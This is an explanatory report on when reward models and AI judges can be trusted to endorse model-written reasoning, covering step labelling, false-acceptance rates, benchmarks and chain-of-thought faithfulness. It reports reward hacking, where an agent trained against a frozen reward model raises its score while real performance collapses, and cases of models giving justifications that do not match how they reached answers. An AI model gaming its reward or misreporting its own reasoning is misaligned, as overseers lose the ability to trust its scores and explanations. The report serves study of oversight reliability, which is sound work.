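# When AI reward models and AI-written justifications can be trusted without checking every step

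## What does trusting without checking each step involve?

Large language models solve many problems by writing out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of words. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the result, often using a score from a reward model, a second model that developers train to score another model's output. The model that produces the output is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward). In this report, an endorsement is a score high enough for a user or developer to accept the reasoning. Often nobody reads each step afterwards.

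This arrangement is older than today's reasoning models. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as a way to make agents act as their users intend. Users give feedback on behaviour, a reward model learns their intentions from that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent on the reward model's scores. The proposal assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The paper argues that having two models lets developers separate trust in the reward model from trust in the policy, but it also raises the concern that agents may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It describes uncertainty about whether anyone could prevent this in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

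### One solution, scored step by step

Qwen, the language-model team at Alibaba, publishes a reward model for mathematics together with a worked example. On Friday some neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint these white and return them. On Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there now? The answer is 24, since 12 pink birds survive the painting, Sunday brings them to 30, and 6 are white. The solution in the example arrives at 30. Shortened, it runs like this:

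| Step | What the solution claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neighbours start with 18 pink flamingos. | 1.00 |
| 2 | A third of 18 is 6, so 12 stay pink and 6 turn white. 12 + 6 = 18, so there are 18 pink and 6 white. | 0.19 |
| 3 | Sunday adds 18 pink: 18 + 18 = 36 pink, still 6 white. | 0.98 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30. The answer is 30. | 1.00 |

Each score is a probability between 0 and 1 that the step is good (what counts as "good" depends on how the developers trained the model). The low score is correctly on the step that counts the six white birds as pink. The next two steps get almost perfect scores, although their numbers are wrong.

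That isn't obviously a fault. Step 3 is a valid addition from a false premise, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, regard the correctness of steps after a first error as ambiguous. Their test of error-finding therefore asks only for the earliest mistake. But the ambiguity matters when the four scores have to be turned into one decision. This solution would fail on its lowest score, 0.19, but might well pass on its average, 0.79, and its last step scored 1.00.

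Qwen's model is a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. An AI judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Here it might write a sentence or two about the white birds in the pink column. An outcome reward doesn't show which step caused a failure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Process reward models do, but someone has to label individual steps to train them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in some reasoning tasks AI judges typically outperform score-only models built on the same base model, though they usually take longer to run.

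### Correct reasoning and faithful justification

A justification is any text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer, such as a chain of thought, a proof or an explanation given afterwards. Trusting a justification can mean believing that its reasoning is correct, so that its steps are true or valid and support the conclusion. It can also mean believing that the justification is faithful, which means that it reports what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

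The literature doesn't always separate faithfulness from soundness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought: each step should make a difference to the answer, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They grant that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. It is cleaner to leave soundness out of the definition, so that a chain of thought can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not its reasoning is sound.

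The corrected solution to the flamingo problem gives 12 pink flamingos after the painting, 30 after Sunday, and a final answer of 30 − 6 = 24. If the model really reached 24 by way of 12 and 30, the argument is correct and the justification is faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case of this kind. While the company's model Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its researchers found internal activity representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64.

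A model could also produce the same corrected solution, word for word, by recalling 24 from training and writing a derivation that leads there. The argument would still be correct, so a reader could use it to count the flamingos, but it would be a false account of how the model got the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has fixed before the chain of thought begins. Anthropic found something similar in addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is sound arithmetic but doesn't match what the researchers saw happening inside the model.

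Qwen's printed solution is probably incorrect but faithful reasoning. The miscount in step 2 gives 18, which leads to 36 and then to 30, so the text at least accounts for the answer. Reading alone can't confirm that the reasoning is faithful. That would require changing the 18 to 12 and seeing whether the answer changed to 24.

Finally, suppose the solution keeps the miscount in step 2 but still ends on 24. The answer is right but the written reasoning is wrong, and the text can't fully explain the answer, since following it literally would give 30. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in a triangle problem, where the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, later adds 13 without comment, and gets the correct perimeter. Incorrect and unfaithful text can also end in a wrong answer. In another version of the triangle problem, the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to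 32 cm, and a model may copy the 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint.

Wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer can also be perfectly faithful. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from a small model into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. If the model really worked that way, its text is an accurate account of a terrible method. Another type is the "miracle step", where the correct result turns up after some confused lines with no derivation at all. Here recall looks like the better explanation. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 top candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. Larger models make such errors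 too. On 32 questions that the team had picked because the small model's right answers to them were all badly reasoned, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers rested on flawed reasoning. (The selection makes that a poor guide to how often it happens in general.)

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and the correctness of the answer across several datasets and models. This suggests that checking whether the text is faithful can't replace checking whether the answer is right, or the reverse.

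This limits what a reward model's endorsement can be evidence of. A reward model takes as input the problem, the written solution and sometimes extra material such as a reference answer. The faithful and unfaithful solutions that end in 24 are identical, so the reward model has no basis for scoring them differently. Its score can be evidence of whether the argument is correct, but not of whether the model that wrote it actually reached the answer that way. That may not matter to someone who only wants the number of flamingos, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem or find out whether something improper influenced it.

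### Three uses of an endorsement

The risk of trusting a score depends on how people use it. In the simplest use, someone accepts a single answer because it scored well. If the reward model gives high scores to one in a hundred wrong answers, a wrong answer has a 1% chance of being accepted.

Trusting a reward model is riskier when it is used to choose among many answers than when it scores only one. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem and writes 100 wrong answers, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistakenly high score. The chance that at least one gets such a score is about 63%, and the system will then keep a wrong answer with a high score.

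Riskiest is training a policy on the scores. In best-of-N selection the policy stays as it was and wrong answers slip through by luck, whereas training makes whatever scored well more frequent, including whatever scored well by mistake. Leike and colleagues reproduced an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's performance according to the reward model went up while its actual game score plummeted. The usual name for this is reward hacking. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often the better choice for selecting answers, but that they may suffer severe reward hacking when they supply the reward in training. A good record in one use therefore doesn't carry over to another. (Many developers also use scores to filter the examples on which they later train a model, which falls somewhere between selection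 and training.)

This order reflects the pressure on the score, not the stakes. Wrongly accepting a single drug dose can do more harm than badly training a model to count flamingos.

### Checks, and what their error rates mean

A check is independent here if its result doesn't depend on the policy's text being right or on the reward model's score. Recounting the flamingos from the problem statement is independent, but asking the policy whether it is sure isn't. A second AI judge may not be independent either. Liu and colleagues report that a judge's ability to tell good solutions from bad is closely related to its base model's reasoning ability, so a judge built on the same base as the policy may well fail on the same problems.

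In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) also distinguish weak checks from strong ones by cost and reliability. A weak check is a fast and fallible signal, such as a reward model's score. A strong check is expensive, and people treat its result as final. The standard example is expert inspection. Strong checks also include formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program checks every step.

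With a strong check as the yardstick, one can state how often a weak check goes wrong. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers, or wrong steps, that the weak check endorses. Kiyani and colleagues call it the type-I error. It's tempting to read a false-acceptance rate of 10% as "10% of what I accept is wrong", but that is a different quantity, the error among accepted, and it also depends on the base rate of errors, meaning how common errors were before any checking. Write $f$ for the false-acceptance rate, $b$ for the base rate and $a$ for the share of correct solutions that the check accepts. Then

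$$\text{error among accepted} = \frac{f\,b}{f\,b + a\,(1-b)}.$$

How often a reward model accepts a solution with a wrong step depends partly on how common such solutions are. Zheng and colleagues had experts look for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right. The experts found them in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set, which had problems up to olympiad level. (Open models from 2024 or earlier wrote the solutions, so current systems will have different rates.) Suppose a reward model accepts 10% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones. About 0.4% of the solutions it accepts on the grade-school problems would be flawed, compared with about 11% on the hardest set. The 11% figure is presumably optimistic, since Liu and colleagues note that reward models can get worse when the difficulty of the problems shifts.

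### Why people don't just check everything

Checking everything is easy for four lines about flamingos. The work of Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of how checking goes on harder problems. Their annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, had passed a proficiency exam and had the reference solution in front of them. They only had to find the first wrong step in solutions that averaged between five and nine steps. Each solution went to three experts, and to a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. Even so, the team threw out about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts could agree. Among the flawed solutions they kept for the hardest problems, the first three experts had agreed on fewer than half. So the strong check takes several specialists per page of mathematics, and it can still be wrong.

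Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that direct human evaluation gets more expensive as chains of thought lengthen and AI agents take more steps. When a task reaches or exceeds expert difficulty, the evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors, and they must then decide whether to trust that model.

When a task has a reference answer, a program can compare it with the model's answer using very little computation. This checks only the final answer, so the solution that miscounts the white birds and still ends on 24 would pass. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this weakness as the motive for process reward models. Many tasks have no reference answer. Creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent work can have several good outcomes, and Yang and colleagues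 write that for such tasks the scores of reward models and AI judges "remain proxies" for what people want.

Checking whether an argument is faithful, rather than correct, can require looking inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

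## What does a reward model's score measure?

A process reward model learns to predict step labels from solutions whose steps have already been labeled. Its score of 0.19 for the flamingo miscount means that, based on its training examples, such a step would probably have been labeled bad. So what the score measures depends on where the labels came from, and most don't come from experts.

### Labels from people and from sampling

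The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023. Annotators followed detailed instructions to mark each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers turned to automatic labels because human labelling was expensive.

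The usual automatic method is Monte Carlo estimation, which needs a reference answer but no annotator. Take a solution up to step $t$, let a policy finish it $N$ times, and count how often it gets the right answer:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

Here $a_k$ is the final answer of the $k$-th continuation, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. This share is the soft label. Many developers instead use a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Zhang's team at Qwen used eight continuations per step.

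Suppose a policy finishes the flamingo solution eight times from step 2, which wrongly lists 18 pink birds and 6 white ones. That makes 24 birds, but only 18 were on the lawn. In six continuations the policy corrects this inconsistency by changing the pink count to 12 and reaches the right answer, 24, so the wrong step scores 6/8, or 0.75. Suppose the same policy also continues a solution to the base 3 subtraction 2121 − 212 eight times, from a step that correctly converts 212 to 23 in decimal. The policy is bad at converting the result back to base 3 and gets it wrong in six continuations, so the correct step scores 2/8, or 0.25.

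With soft labels, then, the wrong step scores higher than the right one, and with hard labels both count as correct. If a policy repairs some mistake only one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations repairs it, which is enough for the hard label to mark the mistaken step correct. Sampling more continuations raises that chance. It also makes the soft label more precise, but that label estimates only the chance that this particular policy succeeds from that step.

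The counts in this example are invented, but the base-3 problem is real. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model on Monte Carlo labels. The model scored the correct conversion of 212 at only 40 out of 100. It scored a step in another solution at 89, even though that step wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime.

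They also compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven different Qwen models to write the continuations. The labels agreed on between 61% and 67% of steps. Using a larger model didn't increase agreement, which was 63% for the largest model (32 billion parameters) and about 66% for the two smallest (1.5 billion). This makes sense because a stronger model fails less often after a correct step but also recovers from more of the wrong ones.

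In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test without human labels. They had two policies label the same 1,000 solutions. The hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower on longer solutions. Whether a step is correct can't depend on which policy continues from it, so one of the two labels must be wrong on each of the remaining 21% of steps.

Xie and colleagues tried to repair the labels by having a language model read each successful continuation. If a later step corrected the step being labeled, the continuation counted as a failure. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. Then, during training, they replaced a label with the reward model's own score when the two differed greatly. They justify this by saying that little noise remains at that stage, which seems inconsistent with labels that still differ from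 the human ones on about three steps in ten. Even so, the resulting model got better at finding errors.

### Is the step right, or is it promising?

Reinforcement learning has a name for a model that predicts eventual success from the current position: a value model. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who trains on Monte Carlo labels is in effect training a value model, when the aim was to check each step. Their comparison of label sources fits this. The model trained on their Monte Carlo labels was the best at picking one of eight answers, getting 65.9% right against 64.9% for the model trained on human labels. At locating the first wrong step the order reversed, and the human labels won easily with less than a third of the data. (The one-point gap in picking answers is small, and simply taking the most common of the eight answers did better than either model, at 66.2%.)

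A step can also be true but useless. In a problem about counting pink flamingos, "18 is an even number" is true but doesn't help find the answer. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) points out that existing process reward models combine error detection and guidance towards the answer in one score. Its proposed model checks for errors first, then uses the results to estimate the step's reward. Someone deciding whether to accept a finished argument mostly needs the error check, since a useless true step does no harm there, but steering a half-written solution requires guidance as well.

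### Labels from AI judges and from raw probabilities

An AI judge can label the steps directly, so the labels don't depend on a policy's luck, but they are only as good as the judge. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues had people with university degrees check labels from three 2024 models, accepting a label only if both the mark and the stated reason were reasonable. The checkers accepted 67% of GPT-4o's labels, 73% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96% of OpenAI o1's. Seeing the judge's reasons may have swayed them, but the gap between the models is too wide for that to explain it.

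Zhang's team combined the two automatic methods in what they call consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and an AI judge agree on where the first error is. Only about 40% of 860,000 solutions remained, but training on these worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The filter still misses a plausible mistake if the judge overlooks it and the policy corrects it in later steps, because both methods then pass the step.

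*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without step labels or reference answers. The method places a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and uses the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to these marks. Suppose the language model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after the first flamingo step, and after the miscount in step 2 it gives "−" 0.7 and "+" 0.3. The hypothesis that step 2 is the first error then scores 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. If "+" gets 0.9 after each of the last two steps, the hypothesis that there is no error scores 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.23. Training moves the reward model towards the more probable hypothesis.

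The method scores many solutions in one long sequence, so that the labels on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. This gave far too high a score to sequences with the same label on every solution, until the team added a correction. The finished model located errors better than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. When choosing among eight answers, it did about as well as an otherwise identical model trained on PRM800K's human labels (60.1% against 60.0%).

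Such a score measures the plausibility that one language model assigns to a step. If that model consistently misjudges some kinds of step, nothing outside it will correct the labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* by Yang and colleagues warns that the less feedback rests on independent evidence, the more prone it is to miscalibration and correlated errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that annotated steps remain particularly important for locating errors, and that a model trained on machine-made pseudo-labels located them very poorly.

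### Most steps are right and most solutions are wrong

Even accurate labels can bias a reward model towards approval. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are. These figures are compatible because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, about 15% of six-step solutions would have no errors.

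Developers usually train on each step separately, with a loss called cross-entropy. For a step with label $y$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and score $r$, the loss is $-[y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)]$. Suppose the model can't tell whether a certain kind of step is right, and a share $p$ of such steps are. The average loss is then

$$-[\,p\log r + (1-p)\log(1-r)\,],$$

which is smallest at $r = p$. If we count every step without a "correct" label as wrong, the best the clueless model can do is to score every step 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.5 it endorses them all, is right about 73% of them, and catches no errors.

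Some evidence of an error may not change the verdict either. Suppose a step has a feature that is twice as common in wrong steps as in right ones. The odds that the step is right drop from 2.7:1 to about 1.4:1, which gives a score of 0.58, so the model still endorses it. The score falls below 0.5 only if the evidence favours an error by more than 2.7:1.

The model's 0.58 is the correct probability if the steps it scores are like those in its training data, but its probabilities will be too high on harder problems with more errors. A cut-off of 0.5 also makes little sense when one bad step ruins the argument.

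Agrawal and colleagues changed the training instead of the cut-off. They gave the model pairs of possible next steps after the same beginning, one right and one wrong, and trained it to score the right one higher. With one of each in every pair, the surplus of correct steps no longer matters, and the false-acceptance rate fell. PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 such pairs, so the team expanded the set to roughly 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. Such a step may be true but come too early, so the score also measures whether a step is in its expected place. A valid solution that skips some working might therefore score lower.

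### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Three common rules take the last score, the lowest score or the product of all the scores. Here are two invented solutions with four steps each:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

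The last score and the product favour A, while the minimum favours B. The right rule depends on what the labels measured. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the steps before it are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product tends to be low for long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, slightly less than the 0.38 from three steps at 0.98 and one at 0.40.

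The product makes much less sense for scores learned from Monte Carlo labels. Suppose a policy has an even chance of solving a problem until the last step settles the outcome. A flawless solution might then score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the product would be 0.125, because it counts the same uncertainty three times. The last score, 1.0, already reflects the earlier progress.

Researchers combine the scores in different ways. Zhang and colleagues multiply them, while Gadetsky and colleagues use the last one, which did slightly better than the product in their tests. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, some published models use the average and others use the minimum or the sum, so two models may differ partly because they combine scores differently.

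Zhang's team also noticed that existing process reward models often give their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. In those cases, the minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, checks the answer rather than the reasoning.

### When an AI judge is right for the wrong reasons

An AI judge writes down its reasons, so a reader can compare them with its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares them with people's reasons, for judges that choose the better of two responses. People had explained their preferences between the responses, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Each judge listed its five main reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model matched these one to one with the human points. The paper defines "rationale consistency" as the average share of the human points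 that the judge's reasons matched.

In one case, a user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, though they also noted that the second omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 checked the lengths and identified three of the four points people had raised. o3-mini identified none of them, and instead credited the response for its emoji and for the words "Under 100 Characters" in a heading.

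The best of 19 models found only around 40% of the reasons human annotators gave. A judge gets no credit for a good reason the annotators didn't mention, so a low score doesn't show that its reasons were bad. Comparing models is more informative. o3-mini picked the preferred response about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model pretending to share its developers' goals, but the measurement provides no evidence of pretence.

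Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts raised consistency to 37%, but by little more than one percentage point on creative writing, which different people had annotated. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the verdicts stopped following from them.

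A judge may pick the right response for bad reasons because it has only two to choose from, so a coin toss would be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models frequently picked the right response with a flawed critique, but very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers and is much harder to get right by accident. The flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues' experts found on olympiad-level problems suggest that this protection weakens as problems get harder. Judges that label reasoning steps right or wrong also choose between two options, so they too could be right for bad reasons.

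Rationale consistency does not measure faithfulness. A judge could choose a response because of its emoji and then list reasons that any human expert would accept.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Most training sets for process reward models stop at the first error. Zhang's team dropped every later step from their Monte Carlo data because they thought a step's validity no longer matters after an error. Training data of this kind contain no steps that follow a known error, which may be why Qwen's model gave almost perfect scores to the two flamingo steps after the miscount. Other developers assume that every step after the first error is wrong.

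Neither choice suits models that go back and correct themselves. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling their solutions. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts afresh without one, is right. Applied to a flamingo solution that recovers, the rules work like this:

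| Step | What the solution claims | If all steps after an error are wrong | With the two new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 18 pink flamingos. | Right | Right |
| 2 | Six turn white, so there are 18 pink and 6 white. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Sunday makes it 36 pink. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | But that was 24 birds on Saturday, and there were only 18. So 12 were pink. | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 12 + 18 = 30 pink, and 30 − 6 = 24. | Wrong | Right |

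Monte Carlo labels err in the other direction on the same solution. A policy that is good at correcting itself will often recover from the miscount in step 2, so that step gets a high label.

The team tested existing reward models on solutions with correct final answers, some with no errors and others with an error that was later repaired. Qwen's model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork's model accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd, which uses Monte Carlo labels, accepted 79% and 27%.

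A user who wants to know whether every line is true is right to reject a repaired solution, but one who only wants to know whether the final argument supports the answer should accept the solution above. Taking the minimum or product of the step scores suits the first purpose, because one low score makes the overall score low even after a repair. Using the last step's score, as Yang and colleagues do, is closer to the second. But this is hard for the reward model, which has to keep track of which earlier claims the solution has withdrawn, and solutions can be long. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, they averaged 26 steps and about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

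The new labels helped, though perhaps mainly because each solution yields more of them. The researchers trained a second model on labels only up to the first error, with extra solutions to make up for the missing labels. It chose answers about as well as the first model on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. On AIME 2024, the model with the new labels did slightly better when choosing among 64 answers, getting seven of 30 problems right compared with five.

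## How often do reward models endorse wrong reasoning?

To measure how often reward models endorse wrong reasoning, researchers need solutions in which they already know where the errors are. Experts can mark the errors that models make on their own, or researchers can plant errors in correct solutions.

Zheng and colleagues took the first approach in ProcessBench. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, 400 of them to grade-school problems and 1,000 to problems from each of three harder sets. A reward model has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The benchmark scores flawed and error-free solutions separately, because a model that approved everything would score perfectly on the error-free ones. Some models came close to approving everything when the benchmark appeared in December 2024. On one set of olympiad-level problems, a small Qwen model acting as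 an AI judge accepted 99% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 2% of the flawed ones. A small Llama model, by contrast, accepted under 2% of the error-free solutions.

The scores from that launch are now out of date, but they show how much difficulty matters. A process reward model that the team had trained on human labels located the first error in 53% of flawed grade-school solutions, but in only 30% of those in the hardest set. ProcessBench counts a miss even when the model flags the wrong step, such as step 4 when the error is in step 2, although a user would still have seen a warning. The model therefore accepted at most 70% of the flawed solutions in the hardest set as entirely correct.

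Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, planted the errors instead. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of flaw, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one, a theorem used where it doesn't apply, or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found that over 92% of the changes had been made correctly. On the benchmark's combined score, people got 83.8 and the best model at launch got 68.8.

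PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, and its published averages imply that these make up a little over a quarter of all the steps marked wrong. A reward model is therefore penalized for approving a step that is true but unnecessary. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored 49 on redundancy but 72 on steps that contradict known facts, so its overall error rate on PRMBench probably overstates how often it misses false statements.

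### What an endorsement is worth

Agrawal and colleagues report how often five models recognise right and wrong steps on PRMBench. The last two columns below use those rates and Bayes' rule to give the probability that an endorsed step is right, first if 73% of all steps are right and then if only half are.

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Endorsed steps that are right (73% right at the start) | Endorsed steps that are right (50% right at the start) |
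|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 79% | 58% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 77% | 55% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 82% | 63% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 84% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 84% | 66% |

The calculation for Qwen's model goes like this. Of 1,000 steps, 730 are right and the model endorses 95.4% of them, which is 696. The other 270 are wrong, and it endorses 69.3% of those, or 187. That makes 883 endorsed steps, of which 696 are right:

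$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{endorsed}) = \frac{0.954 \times 0.73}{0.954 \times 0.73 + 0.693 \times 0.27} \approx 0.79$$

Before seeing the score, one should have been 73% confident in the step. The endorsement adds six percentage points.

This is only an illustration, because the 73% comes from PRM800K and the error rates come from PRMBench. On PRMBench alone, Agrawal and colleagues report that 89.4% of the steps Qwen's model endorses are right, but their rates imply that about 86% of all steps were right.

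An endorsement from this model means little because the model endorses nearly every step, a result of training data in which most steps are correct. Its rejections are much more informative. It rejects about 117 of the 1,000 steps, and 83 of these are wrong, so a rejection raises the probability of an error from 27% to 71%. GenPRM-7B rejects many more steps. It catches 74% of wrong steps but also rejects almost half of the right ones, so a step it rejects still has a 64% chance of being right. Qwen's model is better for deciding which steps to reread, while GenPRM is slightly better for accepting steps unread.

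The model that Agrawal and colleagues retrained on pairs of steps accepts 47% of wrong steps instead of 69%, but it rejects 13% of right ones instead of 4%. If 73% of all steps are right, a step that this model accepts would have an 83% probability of being right.

When half the steps are wrong, a step that Qwen's model endorses has a 58% chance of being correct. That figure assumes the model's error rates stay the same on harder material, but the ProcessBench results suggest that they rise.

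### Frontier judges on hard proofs

The models in that table are small or old by now. Much of the testing has since moved to AI judges and to olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to compare.

In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on model-written proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: right proofs accepted and wrong proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were worse almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs, on average 13 percentage points more than the frontier models. They rejected correct proofs only about one point more often. (Naik and colleagues call the acceptance of a flawed proof a "false negative",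 while most of the literature calls it a false positive.)

The value of 87.7% accuracy again depends on the base rate. Suppose the judge is right 87.7% of the time on correct and incorrect proofs alike. If half the proofs are correct, 88% of those it accepts are correct. If the problems are so hard that only one proof in ten is correct, only 44% of those it accepts are correct.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which judges accept a flawed proof. In one, the judge repeats the invalid step nearly word for word and labels it valid. In the other, it identifies a missing argument, makes one up, and credits the proof with it. One of their remedies uses this tendency to fill gaps. They instruct the judge to repair the proof, then mark it as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial.

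A model's false-acceptance rate depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, so the rate is meaningful only when reported with the prompt. A strict step-by-step prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most of the models, but mostly by making them reject correct proofs as well, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27%.

Whether cheap judges are good enough is disputed. In August 2026, Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared three open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, with the frontier models Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 200 proofs, two of the open models agreed with human pass or fail decisions about as well as the frontier models did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports abandoning GPT-OSS-120B and two other models as judges because each was either too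 inaccurate or biased towards the output of certain models. Grayzel's judges had a correct proof and a marking scheme for every problem, which may explain part of the difference.

*QEDBENCH* (February 2026) found that several judges were too generous in grading university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. If both figures refer to the same proofs, Llama passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed, and these made up at least about a quarter of all the proofs it passed. Those minimums assume that it also passed every proof the experts passed. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18 in abstract subjects, which is a lot on a scale where the best model's overall score was 0.91.

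In the newest of these tests, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs by planting errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts and AI judges scored each proof from 0 to 7. The main measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences in points more than small ones. Two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.76. The AI judges stayed below 0.70 even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

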